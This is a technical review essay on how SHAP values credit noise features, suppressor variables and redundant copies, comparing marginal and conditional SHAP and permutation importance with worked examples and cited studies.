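In the most recent run, Zhu and colleagues obtained 0.82 for ordinary SHAP and 0.85 for out-of-bag SHAP, using 2,000 rows and only five repetitions. They chose leaf sizes between 5 and 20 in their experiments on real datasets, and if they did the same here, larger leaves would explain part of the improvement. The 0.66 figure therefore applies only to one combination of data and forest settings, and is not a general error rate for SHAP.

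### The dispute over missingness

Loecher's 2020 paper concludes from the simulations that SHAP violates missingness, one of the properties Lundberg and Lee derived the method from. In its original form, missingness requires zero attribution for a feature absent from the input being explained. For tree models, it amounts to the dummy axiom, which gives zero attribution to a feature that never adds anything.

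Neither form of the condition depends on the outcome, and passengerID does not meet either one. It is present in the input, and the forest splits on it, so changing a passenger's ID can change the prediction. A SHAP value of zero would hide this. The SHAP value describes the forest correctly, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about who survived the sinking.

By 2023, Loecher had come close to this view. Loecher concludes in the published paper that the effect is a bias only for someone who wants to learn about relationships in the data, and is a true effect for someone who wants to understand the forest, because the forest does use many-valued features more often. Loecher adds that when a model represents the data imperfectly, any importance score must be wrong about either the model or the data.

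*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), an early paper on TreeSHAP, concludes that SHAP values "better recover influential features" than earlier scores for trees. SHAP did recover the real features far better than impurity importance in the 50-feature test. But a feature can influence a model's predictions without influencing the outcome.

A real violation would be a nonzero value for a feature that never changes the prediction. *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection* (2021), citing a textbook by Molnar, warns that TreeSHAP can produce such values. This can happen in the version of TreeSHAP that handles an unknown feature by following both branches of a split and weighting each by its share of the training rows.

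Suppose a tree first splits on z, which is 0 or 1 equally often, and then applies the same test to x on both sides, predicting 1 if x is high and 0 if x is low. The value of z never affects the prediction. By chance, x is high in 50% of the training rows with z = 0 and in 60% of those with z = 1. The average prediction is 0.55, but this version of TreeSHAP raises it to 0.60 once it knows that z = 1. If x is already known, z adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders in which z and x can be revealed, z gets an attribution of 0.025. Marginal SHAP gives z zero, as it does for any feature that the model ignores.

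This flaw does not explain the passengerID result, because Loecher describes the published values as marginal SHAP and the forest does split on the ID.

### What separates large effects from small ones

In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict |X₁ + X₂| from three features, the third of which, X₃, had no connection to the outcome. They then explained the network's prediction at a point near the function's kink, where X₁ + X₂ is zero. SHAP attributed almost nothing to X₃, while LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the case being explained, gave it a substantial share. LIME did the same when they replaced the network with the exact formula, which ignores X₃, so the error came from LIME itself.

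Gajewski and colleagues count the near-zero value as a success for SHAP under the dummy axiom. The axiom requires a zero for the exact formula but not for the trained network, since a network can learn to use X₃, just as the forest learned to use passengerID. The small value mainly shows that this network had learned to ignore X₃, which was easy with three inputs and no random error in the outcome.

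Models give noise features more credit when the outcome contains random error. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 rows in which one feature determined a yes/no outcome and a second, independent feature was useless. They then randomly reversed a fraction of the outcomes and fitted a decision tree and a random forest, with trees at most two splits deep. The useless feature's share of importance, measured by the models' built-in scores rather than SHAP values, changed as follows:

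| Outcomes reversed | Share in the tree | Share in the forest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16% |
| 25% | 0% | 23% |
| 50% | 61% | 45% |

When half the outcomes were reversed, the outcome was random and both features were noise, so the models divided the importance between them somewhat arbitrarily. The single tree ignored the useless feature at all lower error rates. The forest used it even when the outcomes contained no errors, probably because it was the only feature available at some nodes. Deliberate randomness in training can therefore lead a model to use a noise feature even without an accidental pattern in the data.

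Ayad and colleagues found that SHAP values varied widely in this setting, but they advise against LIME and a similar surrogate method when a dataset contains irrelevant features, because both overstated the irrelevant feature's importance. SHAP also agreed least with their benchmark for correct importance, but this result is hard to interpret because the benchmark gives an irrelevant feature credit equal to its correlation with the real one.

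A noise feature that was absent during training is a much easier case. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) inserted a nonsensical feature into the inputs of language models that write code, then measured its share of the attribution with a method based on SHAP. The median share was zero for every model. For one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the mean was 0.011, compared with 0.168 for attributions assigned at random. The models could not have learned a chance correlation between the inserted text and the correct answer, so this experiment tests whether the models and the explanation method ignore irrelevant input. It does not measure how much credit goes to noise that a model has been fitted to.

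The opposite extreme is a small dataset with thousands of noise columns. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* trained networks to classify 60 samples of human lung cells, some infected with influenza, from their proteins and metabolites (small molecules involved in metabolism). It added up to 4,000 columns of random numbers to the metabolite data and trained ten networks at each noise level. As the number of noise columns increased, the SHAP ranking of the real molecules drifted further from the ranking without noise, although the two generally remained similar.

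Even without added noise, retraining the same network from a different random starting point could move a molecule from the top of the ranking to below the median. The experiment also measured how the real features moved in the ranking, not how much credit the noise columns received, so its results can't be compared directly with those for forests.

The drift occurred even in networks whose test accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Similarly, in the simulation by Ayad and colleagues, the forest that gave 16% of its importance to a useless feature classified every case correctly. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use its noise features.

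This is partly because the attribution to a noise feature grows in proportion to the effect the model has learned for it, while the added error grows with the square of that effect. In the example model 0.5x + 0.1z, the noise feature z has a fifth of x's mean absolute SHAP value but adds only 1% to an unavoidable error of 1. Loecher's 2023 paper similarly notes that, in model selection, including useless features often reduces accuracy only slightly but can make the explanations extremely misleading.

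## Does conditional SHAP make the attribution true to the data?

Some researchers call conditional SHAP "true to the data", and marginal SHAP "true to the model", because conditional SHAP takes account of how the features vary together. Conditional SHAP still doesn't generally give a noise feature the attribution of zero that it would get under the target function, because the two versions differ only in how they handle features that depend on each other, and a noise feature is independent of all the others.

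### The case for marginal SHAP

Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation should describe how the model's output responds when we set some inputs by hand. Setting those inputs has no effect on the others, so the left-out inputs should keep their usual distribution, whatever values we set. In causal inference notation, the resulting expected output is E[output | do(X_S = x_S)], where "do" means that we set the values instead of observing them. This equals the marginal value function.

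Their example is a model f̂ = x₁ with two features that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The average prediction is 0.5. When both features are 1, conditioning on x₂ = 1 raises the expected output to 1, because x₁ must also be 1. Conditional SHAP therefore gives x₂ 0.5 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second. The average is 0.25, the same as for x₁, although the model ignores x₂. Marginal SHAP gives x₂ zero.

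Janzing and colleagues also compared marginal and conditional SHAP on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. Marginal SHAP came closer to the correct attributions. But they defined the correct attribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the formula for marginal SHAP, so this result was almost guaranteed.

Sundararajan and Najmi worry that conditional SHAP could mislead fairness reviewers. It can give a large attribution to a feature that the model must not use and does not use, so a reviewer may think the model is sensitive to that feature. In their diabetes example, conditional SHAP gave nonzero attributions to the seven features that the lasso had dropped.

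### The case for conditional SHAP

Marginal SHAP combines values from different rows, which can produce cases that never occur, such as a toddler's height with an adult's weight. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that the model was not trained on such cases, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

They tested this on simulated data with 20 features. In 99% of the rows, all the features lay near the same value, either 0 or 1. The other 1% were outliers, in which the first five features lay near the opposite value from the rest. A detection model classified every row correctly, and a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to those first five features. Marginal SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when the features varied little around 0 and 1, and for two thirds when they varied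 most. Conditional SHAP failed far less often. Marginal SHAP mixes values from different rows, and this created new outliers that distorted its averages.

Marginal SHAP can also give different explanations for two models that behave almost identically on real data. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further to stop responding to the sex feature. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Marginal SHAP gave sex a value of zero in the second network. Conditional SHAP explained both networks similarly, because other features can carry the same information as sex.

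These objections concern correlated features and mostly don't apply to noise features. Any value of a random column can occur with any values of the other features, so replacing its value never creates an impossible case. The other features also can't serve as proxies for it.

### Two cases by hand

Let the fitted model be f̂ = x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The expected value of x₁ given x₂ is ρx₂, so the four values of the game under conditional SHAP are:

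- with neither feature known, 0;
- with only x₁ known, x₁;
- with only x₂ known, ρx₂;
- with both known, x₁.

Under conditional SHAP, x₂ adds ρx₂ if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its attribution is the average, ρx₂/2. x₁ gets the rest, x₁ − ρx₂/2. Under marginal SHAP, knowing only x₂ leaves the expected output at 0, so x₂ gets zero and x₁ gets the whole output.

With a correlation of 0.8, the mean absolute values under conditional SHAP are about 0.58 for x₁ and 0.32 for x₂, so x₂ gets 36% of the total even though the model doesn't use it. This credit reflects a fact about the inputs, since someone who knows only x₂ can partly predict the model's output. It does not depend on how well that output predicts Y.

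Now take the example model f̂ = 0.5x + 0.1z, in which z is independent of x. With only z known, the conditional value is

0.5 × E[X | z] + 0.1z = 0.1z,

because z contains no information about x. Adding z after x also changes the value by 0.1z. So z gets 0.1z under conditional SHAP, exactly as it does under marginal SHAP, and this holds whether z is noise (world A) or a real predictor (world B).

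If a model has the form g(x) + h(z) and z is independent of x, conditional and marginal SHAP both give z the attribution h(z) − c, where c is the mean of h(z). This holds even when the features in x are correlated with each other. If z interacts with other features in the model, the two methods may divide the interaction differently, but both generally give z part of it.

Conditional SHAP can even attribute learned noise to another column. Suppose a second useless column, w, has a correlation of 0.8 with z, as a ticket number might have with a passenger ID. (Strictly, z is then no longer a noise feature, because it is correlated with w, but neither column helps predict the outcome.) If all the variables are normal with variance 1 and the model does not use w, conditional SHAP gives w an attribution of 0.04w.

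| Fitted model | Feature | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂, unused, correlation ρ with x₁ | 0 | ρx₂/2 |
| 0.5x + 0.1z | z, independent noise | 0.1z | 0.1z |
| 0.5x + 0.1z | w, unused, correlation 0.8 with z | 0 | 0.04w |

Both versions of SHAP explain f̂ without using the outcome, so "true to the data" here means true to the correlations among the inputs. Chen and colleagues introduced the phrase in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, where they similarly describe the choice as one between the behaviour of a particular model and "the correlations in the data".

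### When conditional SHAP does reflect the outcome

There is a special case in which conditional SHAP describes how the features relate to the outcome. Frye and colleagues show that this happens when the model is optimal. If f̂ equals the target function f*, the conditional value of a group of features S becomes

E[f*(X) | X_S] = E[Y | X_S],

the best prediction of Y that anyone could make from those features alone. A feature then gets credit according to how much it shifts that best prediction.

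A noise feature gets an attribution of zero in this case, as it does under marginal SHAP, because the model has no error. In world A the model has an error, and the conditional value of any group that includes z contains the extra term 0.1z.

Frye and colleagues compared conditional SHAP with retraining on survey data about drug use. They fitted a random forest to predict whether a person had ever taken LSD from ten yes/no features about other drugs, and it was right for 82.2% of test cases. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These gains agreed with the original forest's conditional SHAP values but not with its marginal ones. This is good evidence that conditional SHAP can show which of several correlated features carry information about the outcome when the model is reasonably accurate.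 But use of any of the ten drugs might go along with LSD use, and the experiment included no random column.

The scores in this comparison also differ from mean absolute SHAP because they use the true answers. For each person, Frye and colleagues explained the probability that the forest gave the person's actual answer, then averaged these attributions with their signs. On new data, a noise feature raises the probability of the true answer in some cases and lowers it in others, so its average attribution is zero. Marginal SHAP averaged in the same way would also give zero, provided that the noise feature has the same distribution in the background data. The zero therefore comes from using the true answers rather than from how the calculation fills in missing values.

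### Three experiments on the choice

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* was partly a reply to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), which argues that such explanations generally fail to serve their purpose. Chen and colleagues answer that each version is meaningful in the right application, and support this with three experiments on linear models.

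In the first, they used US health survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index (BMI), but they included it among the features to explain. Marginal SHAP gave BMI zero. Conditional SHAP gave it some of the credit because it is correlated with features the model uses, and the other features' shares fell.

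BMI is closely related to waist circumference, so it is not a noise feature. A column of random numbers left out of the model would get zero from either version of SHAP, apart from errors in estimating the conditional distributions. BMI's share also doesn't show that BMI predicts mortality. If the researchers had shuffled the death records before training, the model would still have learned small coefficients by chance, and conditional SHAP would have given BMI part of the credit for those.

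The second experiment used data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by their SHAP values. They then set the features to their average values one at a time, up to ten of them, and recorded the change in the predicted log odds of default. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one, which sometimes gave high ranks to features that had little or no effect on the model's prediction.

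This result is almost inevitable because, in a linear model, the marginal attribution of a feature is exactly how much the output falls when that feature moves to its mean. The experiment measured only the model's predicted risk, not whether anyone repaid a loan. If the model had learned to use a noise feature, an applicant who followed the marginal ranking would change that feature, which would improve their score without making them more likely to repay.

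The third experiment comes closest to testing noise features. Chen and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 genes at random as the causal ones and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 measurements plus random error. They then fitted a lasso model and ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP value, once with marginal SHAP and once with conditional SHAP. A random ranking would find an average of four causal genes in every 100. Both rankings did better, and the conditional one found more causal genes by each position in the list.

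This is probably because the lasso dropped some causal genes and kept correlated neighbours instead. Marginal SHAP gives a dropped causal gene zero, while conditional SHAP gives it part of the neighbour's attribution.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads the weight over correlated genes. Marginal SHAP on the elastic net recovered more causal genes than marginal SHAP on the lasso, and about as many as conditional SHAP on the lasso. Estimating the quantities needed for conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. For linear models, then, using a different model can achieve much the same as switching to conditional SHAP.

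The other 960 genes had no effect on the simulated response, but the experiment does not show how much credit they received or why. Some were correlated with causal genes and so contained information about the response. The lasso may have picked others because of accidental patterns in the sample. Conditional SHAP doesn't remove the false credit from any such genes and may pass some of it to correlated genes. The better ranking shows that spreading credit helps recover real features that the lasso dropped, which is a different problem from learned noise.

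### Errors in estimating conditional SHAP

The hand calculations assume we know the joint distribution of the features. In practice, conditional SHAP has to estimate it from data, which can introduce false credit that marginal SHAP avoids.

*Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (2024) gives an example with two independent features, only one of which affects the model's output. The dataset has 100 rows, and the case to explain is an outlier. The simplest estimate of a conditional average is the average output over the rows that match the known values. No other row matches the outlier's value for the unused feature, so this estimate is the outlier's own prediction, 10, when the correct average is 0. The unused feature then gets an attribution of 5, half the prediction.

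Sundararajan and Najmi had already described the general problem. If every feature value in a row is unique in the data, this estimator gives all the features equal attributions, whatever the model does. They note that adding tiny random variations to the diabetes data would make every feature's attribution identical.

The passenger IDs in the Titanic data would be an especially bad case, because each ID matches only one row. Even for a model trained without the ID, this estimator would give it a large share of any unusual prediction, while marginal SHAP would give it zero.

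Better estimators average over similar rows, assume a particular type of distribution or train another model to fill in the gaps, but all of these methods have drawbacks. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* describes a trade-off in which estimators that smooth too little treat chance patterns in the sample as real dependence, while those that smooth too much miss dependence that exists. Sundararajan and Najmi averaged over rows within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the known values. The attributions changed with the width, and there was no clear way to choose it.

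The version of TreeSHAP that follows the tree's branches does not reliably approximate conditional SHAP either. In the drug-use data, Frye and colleagues found that its results were closer to the marginal values than to the conditional ones.

### The choice in recent research

Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. In February 2026, Whitehouse and colleagues wrote that the marginal version had become dominant in recent research and that the most common software uses it. In the same month, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) described the conditional version as standard. That paper estimates conditional SHAP with large models pretrained on tables of data. *shapr* (2025) describes software for computing conditional SHAP in R and Python. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives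 the arguments for both versions and mainly uses the conditional one.

*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) finds that, for the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, conditional SHAP divides up the output correctly but represents the formula poorly. It favours a third approach, which replaces the conditional average with an oblique projection. This accounts for dependence between the features while staying closer to the formula. A value function that follows the formula more closely would still give credit to a noise term in it.

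Marginal SHAP is also called "interventional SHAP", a name that can be confusing. *FADO* (2026), a paper on causal explanations, points out that the method intervenes on the fitted model's inputs, as if no feature influenced any other. If blood pressure depends on weight, changing a person's weight would also change their blood pressure, but marginal SHAP changes only the weight entry. According to *FADO*, the distinction between marginal and conditional SHAP matters for explaining a predictor but does not by itself identify the process that generated the data.

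*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley explanations in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. No version reliably made decisions more accurate than showing no explanation. But conditional SHAP multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58, while marginal SHAP had a small effect that was not statistically significant. The experiment did not examine noise features, but it suggests that users may trust conditional attributions more without making better decisions.

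Statistical tests of only the model's output do not settle whether a feature is noise. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) calls the choice between the two versions of SHAP unsettled and develops confidence intervals for a global form of conditional SHAP. This global score measures how much knowing a feature reduces the squared gap between the model's output and its expected output given the known features. In a simulation with 500 rows and five features, the 95% intervals contained the correct value in 91% to 96% of runs.

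The correct value in that simulation depends on the model's coefficients. For a linear model with independent normal features of variance 1, Gnasso shows that a feature's importance is its squared coefficient. In the example model, the importance is 0.25 for x and 0.01 for z in both world A and world B. With enough rows, the test would find z statistically significant in both worlds, because the model's output depends on z.

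## When do attribution and usefulness differ without overfitting?

Even when a model has learned the target function exactly, SHAP can give a large attribution to a suppressor variable, which looks like noise when we compare it with the outcome alone. A noise feature gets no attribution in such a model.

### A suppressor variable by hand

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recordings. One sensor picks up a brain signal s mixed with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. A second sensor picks up only the disturbance:

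x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The outcome to predict is s. Let s and d be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then x₂ contains no information about the outcome, but subtracting it from x₁ recovers the signal exactly. The target function is therefore

f*(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ = s

If the fitted model is this function, marginal SHAP assigns s + d to x₁ and −d to x₂, which add up to the prediction, s.

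Without x₂, the best prediction is x₁/2, which leaves an error of (s − d)/2 and a mean squared error of 0.5. Dropping x₂ thus raises the lowest achievable mean squared error from 0 to 0.5, half the variance of the outcome, although x₂ predicts nothing by itself.

Under conditional SHAP, the four values of the game are:

- with neither feature known, 0;
- with only x₁ known, (s + d)/2;
- with only x₂ known, 0;
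- with both known, s.

x₂ adds nothing if it joins first and s − (s + d)/2 = (s − d)/2 if it joins second. Its attribution is the average, (s − d)/4, and x₁ gets the remaining (3s + d)/4. The suppressor accounts for 41% of total mean absolute SHAP in the marginal version and 31% in the conditional one.

The conditional value is nonzero because x₂ becomes informative once x₁ is known. If x₁ = 1, then d = 0 implies s = 1, and d = 1 implies s = 0. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes this as collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others influence, as s and d influence x₁ here, and fixing its value creates an association between them. In the paper's diabetes example, a suppressor gets negative attributions for this reason. *cc-Shapley* proposes a version of the Shapley value that accounts for the causal structure.

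A suppressor's attribution persists however large the training set is. A noise feature's attribution shrinks as the model's error shrinks, but the attribution to x₂ is still −d because the target function depends on x₂.

### How attribution methods treat suppressors

Haufe and colleagues studied the weights of linear models, which neuroscientists often read as a map of where the brain responds to a task. In a second example, two classes of recordings differ only in channel x₁, which has a correlation of 0.83 with the class. Channel x₂ contains no information about the class and has a correlation of 0.04 with it in their sample. The best linear combination of the two channels has a correlation of 0.92 with the class and gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. A surgeon who used those weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

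SHAP gives a less extreme ranking in that example because its values also depend on how much each feature varies. The mean absolute marginal SHAP values work out to about 1.56 for x₁ and 0.62 for x₂.

A suppressor can still rank first if it removes noise from several features at once. Suppose the outcome is s₁ + s₂ and three sensors measure s₁ + d, s₂ + d and d. The perfect model adds the first two readings and subtracts twice the third. If s₁, s₂ and d are independent and normal with variance 1, the mean absolute SHAP value is 1.60 for the third sensor, which is the suppressor, and 1.13 for each of the other two.

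*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for many explanation methods on a similar problem, with a yes/no outcome and two features whose random errors can be correlated. It assumes the best possible classifier, so overfitting does not affect the results. Whenever the errors are correlated, marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients (a method based on the model's slopes) and permutation importance all give the suppressor a nonzero value.

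A few methods give x₂ exactly zero. One is the "activation pattern", which Haufe and colleagues proposed as a remedy for linear models. It replaces each feature's weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output. In the sensor example the output is s, so the pattern is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Another is a Shapley value that divides the model's R², the fraction of the outcome's variation it explains, using each feature's correlation with the outcome. The attribution to x₂ therefore depends on the value function, but switching from marginal to conditional SHAP is not enough to make it zero.

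In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) trained linear classifiers on 100 simulated datasets, each containing 1,000 images of 64 pixels. The class affected pixels in the two left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class affected the two upper corners, so it overlapped with the signal in the upper left and appeared alone in the upper right. They then measured how well each explanation method ranked the pixels that carried the signal above the rest.

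At the strongest signal level, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate on new images, but the median AUC for LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP did moderately well, and the activation pattern came close to 1. The SHAP variant accounts for correlations between features, but its average map still highlighted the corner that contained only the distractor.

Learned noise may have contributed to these scores, since the classifiers had no regularisation and reached 60% accuracy on training images that contained no signal. But chance patterns would not consistently produce higher scores in the distractor's corner, whereas using those pixels to cancel the distractor would.

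### False positive or correct description?

In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) treat credit to a suppressor as a false positive. Their method, PatternLocal, takes a linear approximation of the model around one case, which can come from LIME or KernelSHAP, and converts its weights into something like an activation pattern. PatternLocal produced fewer false positives than other methods on a benchmark of non-linear image tasks.

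*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) treats the statistical association property as necessary for most uses of attributions. A method has this property if it gives importance only to features statistically associated with the outcome. In the paper's example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees a large attribution to age could wrongly conclude that the disease is more common at certain ages.

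The attribution is still faithful, and it is correct for someone who uses SHAP to find out what a model relies on, as Molnar and colleagues recommend. The sensor model computes x₁ − x₂, so an attribution of zero to x₂ would wrongly suggest that the model does not use x₂. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused features needs to know which ones the model uses, but they object that a list of those features doesn't explain what role each one plays.

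The statistical association property is also a poor test of usefulness, because it depends only on whether each feature by itself is associated with Y. In the example of two coin tosses that determine Y only in combination, each toss is independent of Y, so any credit to either would count as a false positive. Scientists looking for combinations of genes that cause a disease want to find such features. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that they define importance for one feature at a time and that non-linear problems need further work.

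Both sides agree on what the model does but disagree about what "important" means. The suppressor x₂ has no association with the outcome, yet it lowers the error by 0.5. Calling its attribution a false positive is reasonable if the reader wants to know which measurements reflect the brain signal, but deleting x₂ from the model on that basis would be a mistake.

The difference matters when someone acts on an explanation. If the heartbeat disturbance rises by 1, both sensor readings rise by 1 and the prediction stays the same. If someone raises only the entry for x₂ by 1, the prediction falls by 1. Marginal SHAP describes the second change, which never happens in the recordings.

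A similar problem arises with protected attributes such as sex. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may use sex to remove an irrelevant difference between men and women from another feature. If x₂ in the example were such an attribute, the full model's output would be independent of it. The best model without x₂ would output (s + d)/2, which has a correlation of about 0.71 with the attribute, so removing the attribute would make the predictions depend on it more.

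It is unclear how often suppressors matter in practice. Haufe and colleagues say they are common in real data, but the evidence in these papers comes mainly from constructed examples and simulations. Wilming and colleagues expect that real suppressors will often have some association with the outcome, in which case it is unclear how much credit they should get.

### Redundant copies

A feature can be closely related to the outcome, receive credit and still add nothing. Suppose a dataset records the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. After standardisation, the second column x′ is an exact copy of the first, x. If the target function is 0.5x, these three models make identical predictions on every real row:

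| Fitted model | Marginal SHAP of x | Marginal SHAP of the copy x′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5x | 0.5x | 0 |
| 0.25x + 0.25x′ | 0.25x | 0.25x |
| 2x − 1.5x′ | 2x | −1.5x |

Deleting x′ and refitting the model would not reduce accuracy, so the copy's usefulness is zero in all three cases. Its marginal attribution depends on which of the three models is used, and that choice is arbitrary because they all fit the outcomes equally well. Ridge regression would produce the second model, because an equal split has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25x to each column in every case.

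Deleting only the original column also leaves the expected squared error unchanged, but deleting both it and the copy raises the error by 0.25. Someone who tests the columns one at a time and then deletes every one that adds nothing would therefore lose a useful predictor.

Molnar and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a linear model. They altered its coefficients so that it used two related features, only one of which contributed unique information about the outcome. Shuffling either feature made the predictions worse. When they instead varied each feature only in ways consistent with the other features, only the one with unique information mattered.

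Redundant columns can also change the attributions to the original features. In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on simulated data with two informative features. They then added two random combinations of those features and two columns of noise, and trained the network again. The SHAP values changed substantially, and adding up the parts did not restore the original values. They attribute this to the redundant features, but they added the noise columns at the same time, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

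### Useful features that the model ignores

A model underfits when it is too simple or too constrained to learn a real pattern. A useful feature can then get no credit, which is the opposite of the mismatch that learned noise produces.

Suppose Y = x², where x is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is a straight line. High values of Y occur equally often at both ends of the range of x, so the best slope is zero and the model always predicts the average of Y, which is 1. SHAP therefore gives x an attribution of zero in every case. The model's expected squared error is 2, but a model that could fit a curve would use x to reduce it to 0.

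In the earlier identity, the attribution under the target function is x² − 1 and the attribution of the model's error is −(x² − 1), so the two cancel. The error here removes credit that the feature should receive, whereas with a noise feature it creates undeserved credit.

Molnar and colleagues simulated a less extreme case, in which the outcome depended on the square of one feature and on that feature's product with another. A linear model had high error on both training and test data, and its estimated effects were straight lines that did not match the true ones. A random forest had low training error but much higher test error, a sign of overfitting. A support vector machine, which can fit smooth curves, had low error on both and came closest to the true effects.

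High training error can be a sign of underfitting, but it can also come from randomness in the outcome that no model can predict, and the lowest achievable error is unknown for most real problems. A SHAP value of zero is therefore weak evidence that a feature is useless, unless more flexible models also predict no better with the feature than without it.

### Relationships that change after training

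A model can correctly learn a real relationship and then be applied to data where that relationship no longer holds. Wilming and colleagues mention watermarks in images as an example. If most training photographs of one kind of object come from a source that adds a watermark, the watermark helps identify the object, but only in photographs from that source.

Suppose the example model f̂ = 0.5x + 0.1z was trained in world B, where it equals the target function, and is then used in world A, where z is noise. The attribution to z stays the same, but the 0.1z term, which lowered the error in world B, raises it in world A. The surgery model from the first section had this problem when the meaning of atrial fibrillation changed.

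This is not overfitting, because z did predict the outcome in world B. More training data from world B would only make the model's coefficient more precise, and a test on held-out rows from world B would confirm that z is useful. Discovering the problem would require outcomes from world A.

Suppressors can fail in the same way. If a new sensor filters out the heartbeat, x₁ becomes s, but the old model still subtracts x₂ and predicts s − d. Its expected squared error rises from 0 to 1. The suppressor is now a noise feature, but its SHAP values are still −d, and their variance equals the added error.

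### The cases compared

In this table, a feature's usefulness is how much the best achievable expected squared error rises if the feature is unavailable. The table uses marginal SHAP values.

| Case | Does the model use the feature? | Usefulness | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned noise: z in 0.5x + 0.1z, world A | Yes | 0 (using it adds 0.01 to the error) | 0.1z |
| Suppressor: x₂ in x₁ − x₂ | Yes | 0.5 | −d |
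| Redundant copy: x′ in 0.25x + 0.25x′ | Yes | 0 | 0.25x |
| Underfitting: x in a straight line fitted to x² | No | 2 | 0 |
| Changed relationship: z in 0.5x + 0.1z, trained in world B and used in world A | Yes | 0.01 in training, 0 in use (where it adds 0.01 to the error) | 0.1z |

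## Which measures show whether a feature helps prediction?

The usefulness figures for these cases came from a known target function. With real data, we have to estimate usefulness from recorded outcomes by comparing a model's error with and without the feature's information.

Measures differ in how they remove a feature's information and in what they compare. MCML (2025), the Munich Center for Machine Learning, distinguishes methods that remove a feature from the full model, methods that add it to an empty model that always predicts the same number, and Shapley-based methods that average over many subsets of features. These methods give different results for the two coin tosses that determine Y only in combination. Adding one toss to an empty model does not reduce the expected squared error, while removing it from the full model raises the error by 0.25, the whole variance of Y. The Shapley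 average is 0.125.

The calculations below use squared error and the example model f̂ = 0.5x + 0.1z in world A, where the outcome is 0.5x + ε and z is noise. The random variation ε has variance 1. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that in the training rows x is uncorrelated with z and ε, and z has mean 0 and mean square 1.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when we shuffle one feature's values among the rows:

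PIⱼ = E[(Y − f̂(X with Xⱼ shuffled))²] − E[(Y − f̂(X))²]

Permutation feature importance measures how much a particular model's accuracy depends on having the right value of a feature for each case. Breiman proposed it for random forests in 2001, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici later extended it to any model, according to *Permutation Feature Importance*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning. Some software reports the ratio of the model's error after shuffling the feature's values to its error before, instead of the difference, so 1 means no importance.

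The example model's error on a row is ε − 0.1z. After shuffling z, the error is ε − 0.1z′, where z′ comes from another row. On held-out rows, z and z′ are both independent of ε, so the expected squared error is 1 + 0.01 before and after shuffling, and the permutation importance is 0.

On the training rows, z and ε are correlated by accident. Least squares chose the coefficient 0.1 because the average of zε over those rows was 0.1. The mean squared error before shuffling is therefore

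mean of ε² − 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.01 = mean of ε² − 0.01

Shuffling z breaks the accidental link, which removes the middle term and leaves the mean of ε² plus 0.01. The permutation importance on training rows is the resulting increase in error, 0.02, which would wrongly suggest that z helps prediction. Molnar's chapter therefore recommends using held-out rows.

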